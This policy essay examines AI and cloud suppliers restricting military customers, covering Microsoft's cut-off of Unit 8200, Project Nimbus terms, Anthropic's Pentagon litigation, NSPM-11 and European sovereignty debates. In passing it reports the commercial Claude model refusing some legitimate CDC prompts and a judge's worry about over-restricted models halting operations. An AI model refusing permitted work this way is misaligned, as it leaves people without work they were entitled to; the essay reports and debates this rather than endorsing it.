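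Microsoft did not announce a formal finding of breach. Its terms let it restrict AI services without one if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that a customer has broken the rules. For other services, it may suspend only as much as is reasonably necessary, normally after giving notice. According to the June 2026 summary, the company gave Israeli officials a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms.

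Microsoft disabled some subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but has not published a list of them. Smith did not name the unit, although press reports identified it as Unit 8200. He said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. The ministry also kept its Office and Windows licences, professional services and other Azure accounts. The AP asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, but the company would not answer, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to another provider.

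Some people think companies should not make such decisions. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the AP in May 2025 that Microsoft's terms were like a tank manufacturer telling a country what it could use its tanks for. Unlike Israel's government, which answers to voters and courts, Smith answers to a board. OpenAI concedes in its principles for national security partnerships that it "is not elected". Berger, who supports a role for companies, still worries that if Microsoft objects to a surveillance programme itself, and not just to hosting it, it might have to object when the same officers use Word or Excel.

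Smith wrote in response that Microsoft is not a government and, like every company, decides what to sell. This is a fair point, since Israel remained free to build its own storage or rent someone else's. The comparison with tanks is also incomplete, because a tank manufacturer is no longer involved once the tank has left the factory, whereas Microsoft was storing the recordings on its own machines and would have continued to store them if it had done nothing.

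The appeal to elections is also weak because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections. A government's democratic mandate counts for less when the people it monitors had no part in giving it, as is the case with almost all foreign intelligence.

The objection is stronger when it concerns procedure. Microsoft wrote the rule, ran the investigation, weighed the evidence and chose the penalty, then published its own summary instead of Covington's report. The Israeli ministry could reply but had no independent body to appeal to. Berger wants companies to publish clear policies in advance, and suggests that American lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions. He also warns that if companies often cut off security agencies whose data they hold, agencies will avoid foreign providers. The day after the announcement, Bet Levi (2025) asked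 in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* whether the Israeli military depended too much on American companies.

### What changed in 2026

Covington finished its review after September 2025, and its factual findings did not change. Microsoft published its summary and a set of reforms in June 2026, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported on 5 June. The company is tightening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and will review its policies periodically as projects or political conditions change. Employees will get more guidance on acceptable use and can report concerns anonymously through a new channel, Trusted Technology Review.

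Another reform concerns Microsoft employees outside the United States who hold security clearances. Microsoft says little about the reason, but it is probably that an engineer with a clearance from an allied government may know exactly how that government uses Azure and be forbidden to tell headquarters.

Something like this may have happened in Israel. The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, after the company investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of its systems. Several managers in its governance division reportedly left too. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reports that headquarters put the French subsidiary in charge during the investigation. The Decoder points out that the June summary mentions none of this.

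At any company that sells to a foreign army, the staff who know the customer best are usually citizens of the customer's country and may sympathise with its war. Enforcing a limit written in Washington state then depends on people in Tel Aviv or Warsaw reporting their own army.

Opinions of the reforms differ widely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, treats Microsoft as evidence that accountability to a company's own standards is possible, "even if incomplete". *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* (HG, 2026) reports that No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, called the investigation a sham. EFF's judgement seems closer to the evidence, because Microsoft did withdraw services from an important customer. But the reforms include no list of forbidden military uses and no promise to announce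 the next suspension, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether they work.

European regulators may provide the independent judgement that the company's review lacked. EU data protection law applies to companies that process personal data through establishments in the EU, wherever the people concerned live, so it can cover a Palestinian's phone call on a Dutch server. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft over the Israeli military's data.

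Another complaint followed a year later, about a service that the cut-off did not affect. On 7 December 2026, the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the campaign organisation Eko asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians must request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app* reports that the groups rely on records from a Microsoft whistleblower, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. The records allegedly show that servers in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, handle the app's authentication, security and monitoring. A regulator can demand documents, issue a binding decision on whether a company was allowed to process the data, and impose a fine, though it cannot easily judge a military campaign.

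### Pressure from staff, campaigners and customers

Employees had protested long before Microsoft acted. In October 2024 it fired Hossam Nasr, who had helped organise an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. By September 2025 more than a dozen employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests. Nasr called the cut-off a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that most of the contract was untouched.

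Human rights organisations made similar demands. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision and asked Microsoft to examine all its contracts with Israel. According to Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), a coalition published a letter in October 2025 that it had earlier sent Microsoft privately. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) records that legal groups issued a second formal warning about the remaining contracts on 7 December 2026.

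Sceptics worry that companies will enforce whatever their staff feel most strongly about. The war in Gaza brought protesters onto Microsoft's campus, while another ally's bombing campaign might attract little notice in Seattle. An allied ministry could then lose a service because software engineers opposed its war, even if it had behaved better than a customer whose conduct got no attention.

The Microsoft case only partly supports this worry. The company said that concerns from employees and the public, along with press reports, had prompted its first review. That review cleared the Israeli ministry, and Microsoft kept dismissing protesters. It changed its mind when it had evidence about a particular system. Staff pressure seems to have determined whether the company investigated, and to have had less effect on what it concluded. Wars that nobody protests about would still be left out. Microsoft's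 new reviews of conflict-affected areas might help if they also cover those wars.

Commercial pressure mostly discourages such limits. The Israeli ministry reportedly wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one expires at the end of 2026, and its technology units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which supply the government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. Other factors may have contributed, but a sales manager would conclude that enforcing limits loses business. The UN principles do not excuse a company because its competitors are less scrupulous, so Microsoft would have had to act anyway. But a limit that only one company enforces is expensive for that company and makes little difference to a customer who can buy elsewhere.

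### What the other companies forbid

The main companies do not have a common standard. Their published policies are also an imperfect guide to what a defence ministry may do, because governments often negotiate their own terms. Anthropic's March 2026 usage policy openly provides that it may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it considers the safeguards adequate, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces part of the contract under which the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models.

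| Company and terms | Weapons and targeting | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, standard terms | AI services: no use that can harm people. All online services: where a failure could kill, the customer bears the risk. | No mass surveillance of civilians, according to Smith. AI services: no ongoing surveillance of individuals without consent. |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control | No mass domestic surveillance |
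| Anthropic, general policy | Provisions on weapons development, which it revised in November 2026 | Limits on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring |
| Google, ethics policy | In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use its AI for weapons | It dropped its pledge on surveillance at the same time |

The Anthropic row draws on Anthropic's *Usage policy update* and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks later changes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who reach its models through cloud providers and resellers. This matters because the Israeli military obtained OpenAI's models from a reseller. In 2025, Amazon's responsible AI policy barred customers from using its AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

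Microsoft's terms contain a large exception to what look like strict limits on targeting. Customers may not use an online service where its failure could kill someone, "except in accordance with" a section on high-risk use. That section lets them go ahead at their own risk if they build in safeguards and cover Microsoft's legal costs. The code for AI services is stricter and bars any use that can harm people, yet Microsoft sells AI to armed forces, whose work includes harming people.

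The companies' limits also protect different people. Smith's principle applies to civilians in every country. OpenAI's red line is about *domestic* surveillance, and Anthropic refuses mass domestic surveillance but supports lawful foreign intelligence. Under terms like these, Unit 8200 could have argued that Palestinians' phone calls were foreign intelligence, and the archive might have been permitted. Citizens of allied countries, such as Belgians, have a similar reason to be uneasy, because a limit on domestic surveillance in a Pentagon contract does not protect them.

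Few of the published rules distinguish an ally's armed forces from those of the company's home country. Microsoft's terms are the same for all customers, although it is unclear whether it would treat the National Security Agency as it treated Unit 8200. Anthropic's clause doesn't specify which governments qualify for tailored terms, so the company can favour its own government, an ally or neither. Meta has made the clearest distinction. The licence for its Llama models barred military use, but in November 2024 Meta gave American national security agencies permission, then extended this to the other Five Eyes countries and, in September 2025, to several more allies and NATO. Allies ended up with nearly the same access as the Pentagon, but they got it later and at Meta's discretion.

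The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If an allied ministry signed the same wording with its own name in place of the Pentagon's, it could loosen part of the limit by rewriting its own policy.

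## The case for leaving every lawful use to the buyer

Some officials and defence experts see nothing wrong with a buyer loosening a limit on autonomous weapons by itself. They think a state that buys AI for its defence should answer to its own law for how it uses the technology, and that companies should sell for "any lawful use". This means the buyer may do whatever its law permits and the company adds no limits.

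Their most urgent reason is that soldiers cannot rely on a tool that someone else can shut off. Suppose the invented ministry's analysts are searching intercepted messages while one of its convoys is on the road, and the provider cuts off access because it decides the searches break its policy. The analysts lose a source of warnings that the convoy's commander had planned around. Even if the provider never did this, the ministry would have to prepare for it by keeping a second system, or enough linguists to work without the model, and would lose much of the benefit of buying it.

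Accountability is a second reason to leave lawful uses to the buyer. A soldier who commits a war crime can face a court martial, and so can the officer who ordered it. The defence minister answers to parliament. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check that new weapons are lawful. A company executive who blocks an operation answers to nobody outside the company for the consequences. A company veto could also make it harder to assign blame, because a commander whose strike killed civilians could point out that the supplier's filter had allowed the request.

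Suppliers also see only fragments of an operation. A request to list the entrances to a building could come from officers planning a hostage rescue or a bombing. The officers know which they are planning, but the company sees only the request, and on a classified network it may not see the request at all.

The accountability argument is weakest when the people at risk are foreigners, as in the Unit 8200 case, because they have no vote in the buyer's country and often cannot sue in its courts. Supporters can reply that a software company is not accountable to those people either.

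### Project Nimbus

Israel wrote this position into its 2021 contract with Google and Amazon, a $1.2 billion deal called Project Nimbus to supply cloud computing to its government, including the defence establishment. A finance ministry lawyer told reporters at the time that the companies could not shut down the service in response to a boycott or refuse to serve particular government bodies.

On 29 October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call published more of the terms, using leaked finance ministry documents that included a final version of the agreement. They reported that Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. The government may use the services as it likes, as long as it does not violate Israeli law, infringe copyright or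 resell the technology. Israeli officials had feared that employees or shareholders might push the companies to withdraw. Microsoft, which later cut off services to Unit 8200, also bid for Nimbus. Sources told the reporters that its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands.

These terms remove both a company's veto and its right to cut off service. If journalists found an archive of phone calls on Google's servers, as they did on Microsoft's, Google would have to keep serving the customer or break the contract.

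Other terms dealt with foreign demands for data. A foreign court can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid the company to tell the customer. Israel wanted to know about such orders anyway, so under the reported arrangement the company would send the Israeli government a payment within 24 hours of handing over the data, with the amount based on the telephone dialling code of the country that had asked. An American demand would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels, because the US code is 1, and an Italian demand to a payment of 3,900, because Italy's code is 39. If the company could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

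Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong." It also said that its own terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the leaked terms. Amazon denied having any process for getting around confidentiality obligations. The Israeli finance ministry denied that it makes companies break the law but would not discuss terms it considered confidential. The reporters did not describe any payment that either company had made.

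If the documents are accurate, Israel secured a great deal from the companies but little from their governments. A contract can stop Google from closing an account because it dislikes what the customer is doing, but it cannot exempt an American company from an American court order. Israel seems to have understood this, since it would probably not have needed a coded signal if it could have blocked the orders.

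### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The United States has made a similar demand as a buyer. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a version called Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for the public. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

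Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

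On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a "supply chain risk" or compel it to provide Claude without its limits on use, under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. It gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

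A four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during military operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders at an earlier meeting had expected the Pentagon to phone the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

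Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law sends challenges to a different one. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the older law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court was unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war for the sake of what it called "a single private company". The two courts later reached opposite final rulings.

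| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. | On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. |
| Position in November 2026 | The label has no effect, and a permanent injunction prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's order. | The label remains in force. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. |

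Anthropic's lawyers argue in their rehearing petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

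### Could Claude have stopped in the middle of an operation?

Much of the case for any lawful use rests on the fear that a supplier might shut off access during an operation, and the litigation is the best available evidence about it. Michael warned in a declaration on 17 March that Anthropic might do this, but a week later he wrote only about the risks of new versions. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to do what Michael feared. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company cannot see what users ask it, change it or switch it off. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two limits.

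The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but ruled that they did not matter. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each future version of Claude in training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever or, in Judge Gregory Katsas's words, use systems "trapped in amber". Katsas also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

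A model could refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, even if no one at the company intervened. Something like this happened in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it for use, so they have a good chance of finding such refusals before soldiers encounter them.

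The Pentagon therefore had little reason to fear a sudden stop. An ally that uses an ordinary hosted model has more reason, because the company can still change or withdraw the model. Leaving a supplier is also hard. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, even though it considered Anthropic an unacceptable risk. A smaller ministry with fewer engineers could easily need longer.

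Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to insist on contracts that allow any lawful use, and Anthropic doesn't either. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei had offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. The parties disagreed over whether the government could punish a company for refusing, rather than only take its business elsewhere.

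Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought the 2018 law was about sabotage and deception, and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor who openly enforces a restriction. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026, two months after it had applied the label to Anthropic. If Henderson and CCIA are right, other suppliers' acceptance of any lawful use is weak evidence that they think it is a good standard.

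### What National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 requires

On 5 June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position policy for every national security agency. Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

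It is unclear whether the words about knowledge and approval apply only to modification or to the whole list. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies them to the whole list, so a company could disable a system if officials had agreed beforehand. That reading makes more practical sense, since somebody has to be able to take down a faulty model.

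Read strictly, the word "capability" in section 2(c) would require agencies to hold the model themselves or run it where the developer has no access, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. A company that runs a model on its own machines can still switch it off, even if a contract takes away its right to do so. OpenAI's arrangement, which includes its own safety software and a right to terminate, is hard to reconcile with this reading. The mention of contractual clauses, however, suggests that a promise may be enough.

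Section 3(b) requires agency heads to direct the termination of contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

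A single refusal would probably not count as "repeatedly". The memorandum also never uses the phrase "any lawful use", so a company with a purely contractual limit and no means of enforcing it might comply with section 2(c). The Pentagon could still cite Hegseth's January order as a reason not to buy from that company.

Supporters of the memorandum can point to section 2(d), which keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and forbids unlawful surveillance. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees a government trying to manage its dependence on technology it did not build and cannot easily replace. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, agrees that responsibility belongs with people in the chain of command, and notes that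 experts from both parties have argued this for years. But he doubts that many people will trust this administration to apply the rules, because it has behaved as if nothing constrained executive power. A harsher critique from the civil liberties group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service.

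### Washington as buyer and as seller

The memorandum protects American forces from suppliers. It offers no similar protection to allied forces that buy from American companies, and it mentions allies only as partners for sharing findings about foreign AI threats. In the same month, the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic took two models away from allied customers along with everyone else. Washington therefore rejects any outside power to switch off its own military AI, but claims the power to control what others may use, as it has long done with exported weapons. Michael has taken both positions. He called a supplier's ability to alter a model an unacceptable threat, and he also vowed to use export controls against uncooperative AI companies.

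Defenders of this stance can argue that it is consistent because a government, not a company, decides in both cases. The memorandum is directed at commercial entities and adversaries, and does not forbid one friendly government from setting conditions for another. An exporting state may also share responsibility under international law for what a buyer does with its help, whereas a buyer has no such responsibility for the seller. Some models could do great damage if a careless customer let them leak, so the state where they were built has a reason to control who has them.

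The critics' best reply to the argument about soldiers is that a Dutch unit that loses its model in the middle of an operation is in the same danger whether a company in San Francisco or an official in Washington made the decision. The democratic argument is also weaker when applied to allies. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of American forces, but Dutch voters elected neither Trump nor Amodei. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, any person able to deny a system's function can be a risk, whatever their motives. An allied government that adopted this test would have to list the US government as a risk.

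It would be hasty to conclude that the United States should give up every power over its exports that it denies its own suppliers.

Conditions that a buyer knows before it signs are easier to defend than a sudden cut-off, because the buyer can refuse them, plan for them or choose another supplier. The defence of Washington's stance therefore works reasonably well for licences with stated terms, but badly for an order that arrives after an ally has built its operations around a model.

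### Whose law decides what is lawful

The meaning of "any lawful use" depends on the customer. In a Pentagon contract, "lawful" means lawful under American law. If the invented ministry signed a contract with the same words, they would refer to its own country's law, so the same model could be open to different uses in each country.

A licence for every lawful use sometimes permits an ally less than it permits American forces. Germany has joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines and the United States has not, so German officers could not lawfully use a model to plan a minefield that American officers could. Countries also read shared rules differently. American military lawyers accept attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil that pays for its weapons, while many European lawyers think a target must contribute to military action more directly.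 A model that proposes targets on the American reading could suggest strikes that an ally's own lawyers would reject.

An "any lawful use" standard can allow an ally more surveillance than the supplier's government would like. American law restricts how American agencies may spy on Americans, but to an ally's intelligence service, Americans are foreigners. The ally's ministry could use an American model to search Americans' messages whenever its own law allowed it. Two allies could each use the same product to spy on the other's citizens without breaking their contracts.

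The most serious objection to the standard is that some uses have hardly any law to test them against. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the main American rule on them is the Pentagon directive that the June memorandum told the Secretary to update within 90 days. When technology moves faster than legislation, "lawful" can mean little more than "not yet prohibited". Amodei made a similar objection about surveillance. Supporters answer that the remedy is to pass a law. Nguyen wants Congress to pass one so that neither the executive nor a company draws the line alone.

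In military and intelligence matters, the government's own lawyers usually interpret the law, often in secret. After 2001, US Justice Department lawyers advised that brutal interrogation methods were lawful, and the department later withdrew the advice. A supplier required to allow any lawful use would have had to accept that advice until it was withdrawn.

An American company that lets an ally put its product to any lawful use must still obey American export rules and court orders, however, and if it stores the ally's data in the Netherlands, European data protection law may apply too. The contract removes only the company's own limits, so an ally that also wants to avoid limits set by foreign governments needs a system outside their jurisdiction.

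## The case for AI that no foreign supplier can switch off

Many Europeans want their armed forces to have AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. Most of them are happy to go on buying American technology, but they think an ally should not depend for its defence on AI that another state, even a friendly one, can withdraw. A government withdraws a service when it disagrees with the customer, so an ally is most likely to lose its AI during a war or a crisis, when it has the least time to replace it.

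*Europeanising NATO* (2026), published by ICDS in Estonia, which borders Russia, makes this case for the whole alliance. It looks ahead to a NATO in which Europeans do more of the defending. Fix and Fiott note that the Pentagon is already reviewing how to shrink its forces in Europe. ICDS argues that European commanders will need advanced models to coordinate missile strikes with operations such as jamming and hacking, and that they must be able to do this without the United States. Otherwise Washington would still control the software that directs European soldiers.

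ICDS also worries about the rules for military AI. NATO members had begun to agree on principles for its responsible use, and European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. ICDS thinks the second Trump administration has dropped many of the concerns behind those principles and now puts speed first. If so, a European ministry could keep its American supplier and still find that the next version of a weapon no longer met the ministry's standards.

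Tinline, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, sees a similar bargain facing Britain, in which the United States offers the most advanced defence technology at the expense of sovereignty. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exporting complete packages of American AI, with the expectation that they would cement allies' dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Washington's June 2026 memorandum also tells US agencies to draw on diverse suppliers, which is roughly what the two recommend to allies.

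### What Ukraine has already learned

Ukraine offers the best evidence that a supplier's government will use such powers in wartime. Britain and France gave it Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile that the French call SCALP. At first Kyiv could not fire the missiles at targets inside Russia because their mission-planning software and data fell under ITAR, the American arms export rules, and Washington had to approve their use. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* cites this as a warning about military software in general. The restriction dated from Joe Biden's presidency, so Europeans cannot blame it on Donald Trump alone.

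*Ukraine Shows Why We Can't Trust Palantir* (Cellan-Jones, 2026) reports that in October 2026 critics accused Elon Musk's company SpaceX of limiting the speed of its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine so that Ukrainian forces could not track Russian drones. Musk answered that the US government owns and controls Starshield, the military version, and that the American military and ultimately the president decide any limits on it. The alleged motive remains unproven. But if Musk is right about who decides, Ukraine could not have solved the problem by negotiating a better contract with SpaceX.

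### What allies asked for in June 2026

Allies got their own warning on 12 June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days later.

G7 leaders mainly discussed how to regain access. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the leaders had considered a scheme to give access to a limited number of "trusted partners". According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, one reason was that the models would help G7 countries strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

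It is less clear what answer they received. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), in which the conservative American outlet Human Events summarized another report, said the administration would refuse. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The G7 has no formal powers, so the promise was not binding.

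France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was the most critical. An Al Jazeera article in the Dominican Republic Post, *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), reports that he called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but the limits a "bad thing", and called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". He also warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said a solution should not be "discriminatory against partners". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, stressed that Europe and the United States rely on each other's technology. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europe needed to catch up.

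Macron's warning about building on such models is an argument for independence, and so, in a way, is Merz's. The other statements are appeals to Washington to treat its partners better. A trusted-partner scheme would do that, but it would leave allies as dependent as before.

Washington gave way within weeks. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model, and on 1 July foreign users regained Fable with tighter safeguards. But the allies gained no right to keep the access that an American official had taken away. Even Britain, one of the closest allies, has no guarantee of access. According to *Locked in*, from the Institute for Public Policy Research in London, the US government has also asked AI companies to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers.

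### What governments decided and what they only declared

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Before the summit, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies were pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate at first. She expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. The summit's declaration dealt with AI, but not mainly with access. According to ECFR, the allies pledged to develop AI models, drones and a shared "warfighting cloud" and to make them work together.

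That pledge could deepen the dependence that worried them, because whoever writes the common standards will influence how every ally runs its forces. ECFR cites the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones from different manufacturers. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution, and European manufacturers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of the code. ECFR interviewed developers at only two companies, so this is thin evidence about the software, but any shared system would raise the question of who maintains it.

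The firmest British decisions came before the cut-off. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a directive in March 2026 classed AI as critical to national security and told departments to prioritise British suppliers. The government has also launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies. On 3 June a committee of MPs called the public sector's reliance on Palantir, an American data company, an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). The committee recommended that the government use a 2027 break clause to leave Palantir's contract with the National Health Service, which concerns hospitals rather than defence.

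No allied defence ministry appears to have announced dropping an American AI supplier because of the June order. The clearest example of a customer changing supplier after a cut-off is still the Israeli military, which moved work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, both also American. NATO was still working with OpenAI in November.

This does not prove that ministries are unconcerned about the risk, because military contracts run for years and a ministry might not want to reveal a weakness. The British contract for Arondite's Cobalt platform, which lets the armed forces swap models from different suppliers, is a modest step towards independence. But buying from a British company does not guarantee independence, since its product may send queries to an American model.

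### Galileo and the fear of losing GPS

Europe has faced a similar problem before, with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe fund its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. European governments also wanted the industry and the jobs, but Galileo's design included an encrypted signal for government users, which they would hardly have needed if they had trusted GPS completely.

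The political side of the comparison fits AI well. Friendly governments could not make a promise of access fully credible, so their allies paid for a duplicate. Woodward and Rogoyski think credibility is an even bigger problem with AI, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. The European case is also stronger for AI because Washington did withdraw Fable and Mythos, whereas it never switched off GPS for its European allies.

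The comparison with Galileo fits less well on engineering. A navigation system does the same job for decades, so once Galileo worked about as well as GPS, Europe only had to maintain it and replace old satellites. An AI model that matches the best American one today will be behind within months. Galileo was also slow, and began offering services only in December 2016, more than 16 years after the United States stopped degrading GPS. An AI programme that took as long would have to compete with systems that nobody can predict today.

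Galileo is a better precedent for building a fallback to American AI than a rival. The European Union and the United States agreed in 2004 to make their satellite navigation signals compatible, and an ordinary phone now uses both. Europeans therefore gained a fallback while keeping both GPS and the alliance. A ministry could copy this arrangement with software that normally uses an American model but can switch to one on the ministry's own machines.

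### What Europe could build, layer by layer

Whether a country can afford such a fallback depends on which part of the system it tries to own. The costs below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who treat them as rough estimates.

| Layer | Scale or cost | What a foreign state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported processors each | Refuse the next order |
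| Data centres | $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 processors, and close to $40 billion for a one-gigawatt site | Order a foreign owner to close the account |
| Running a model at home | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withhold later versions |
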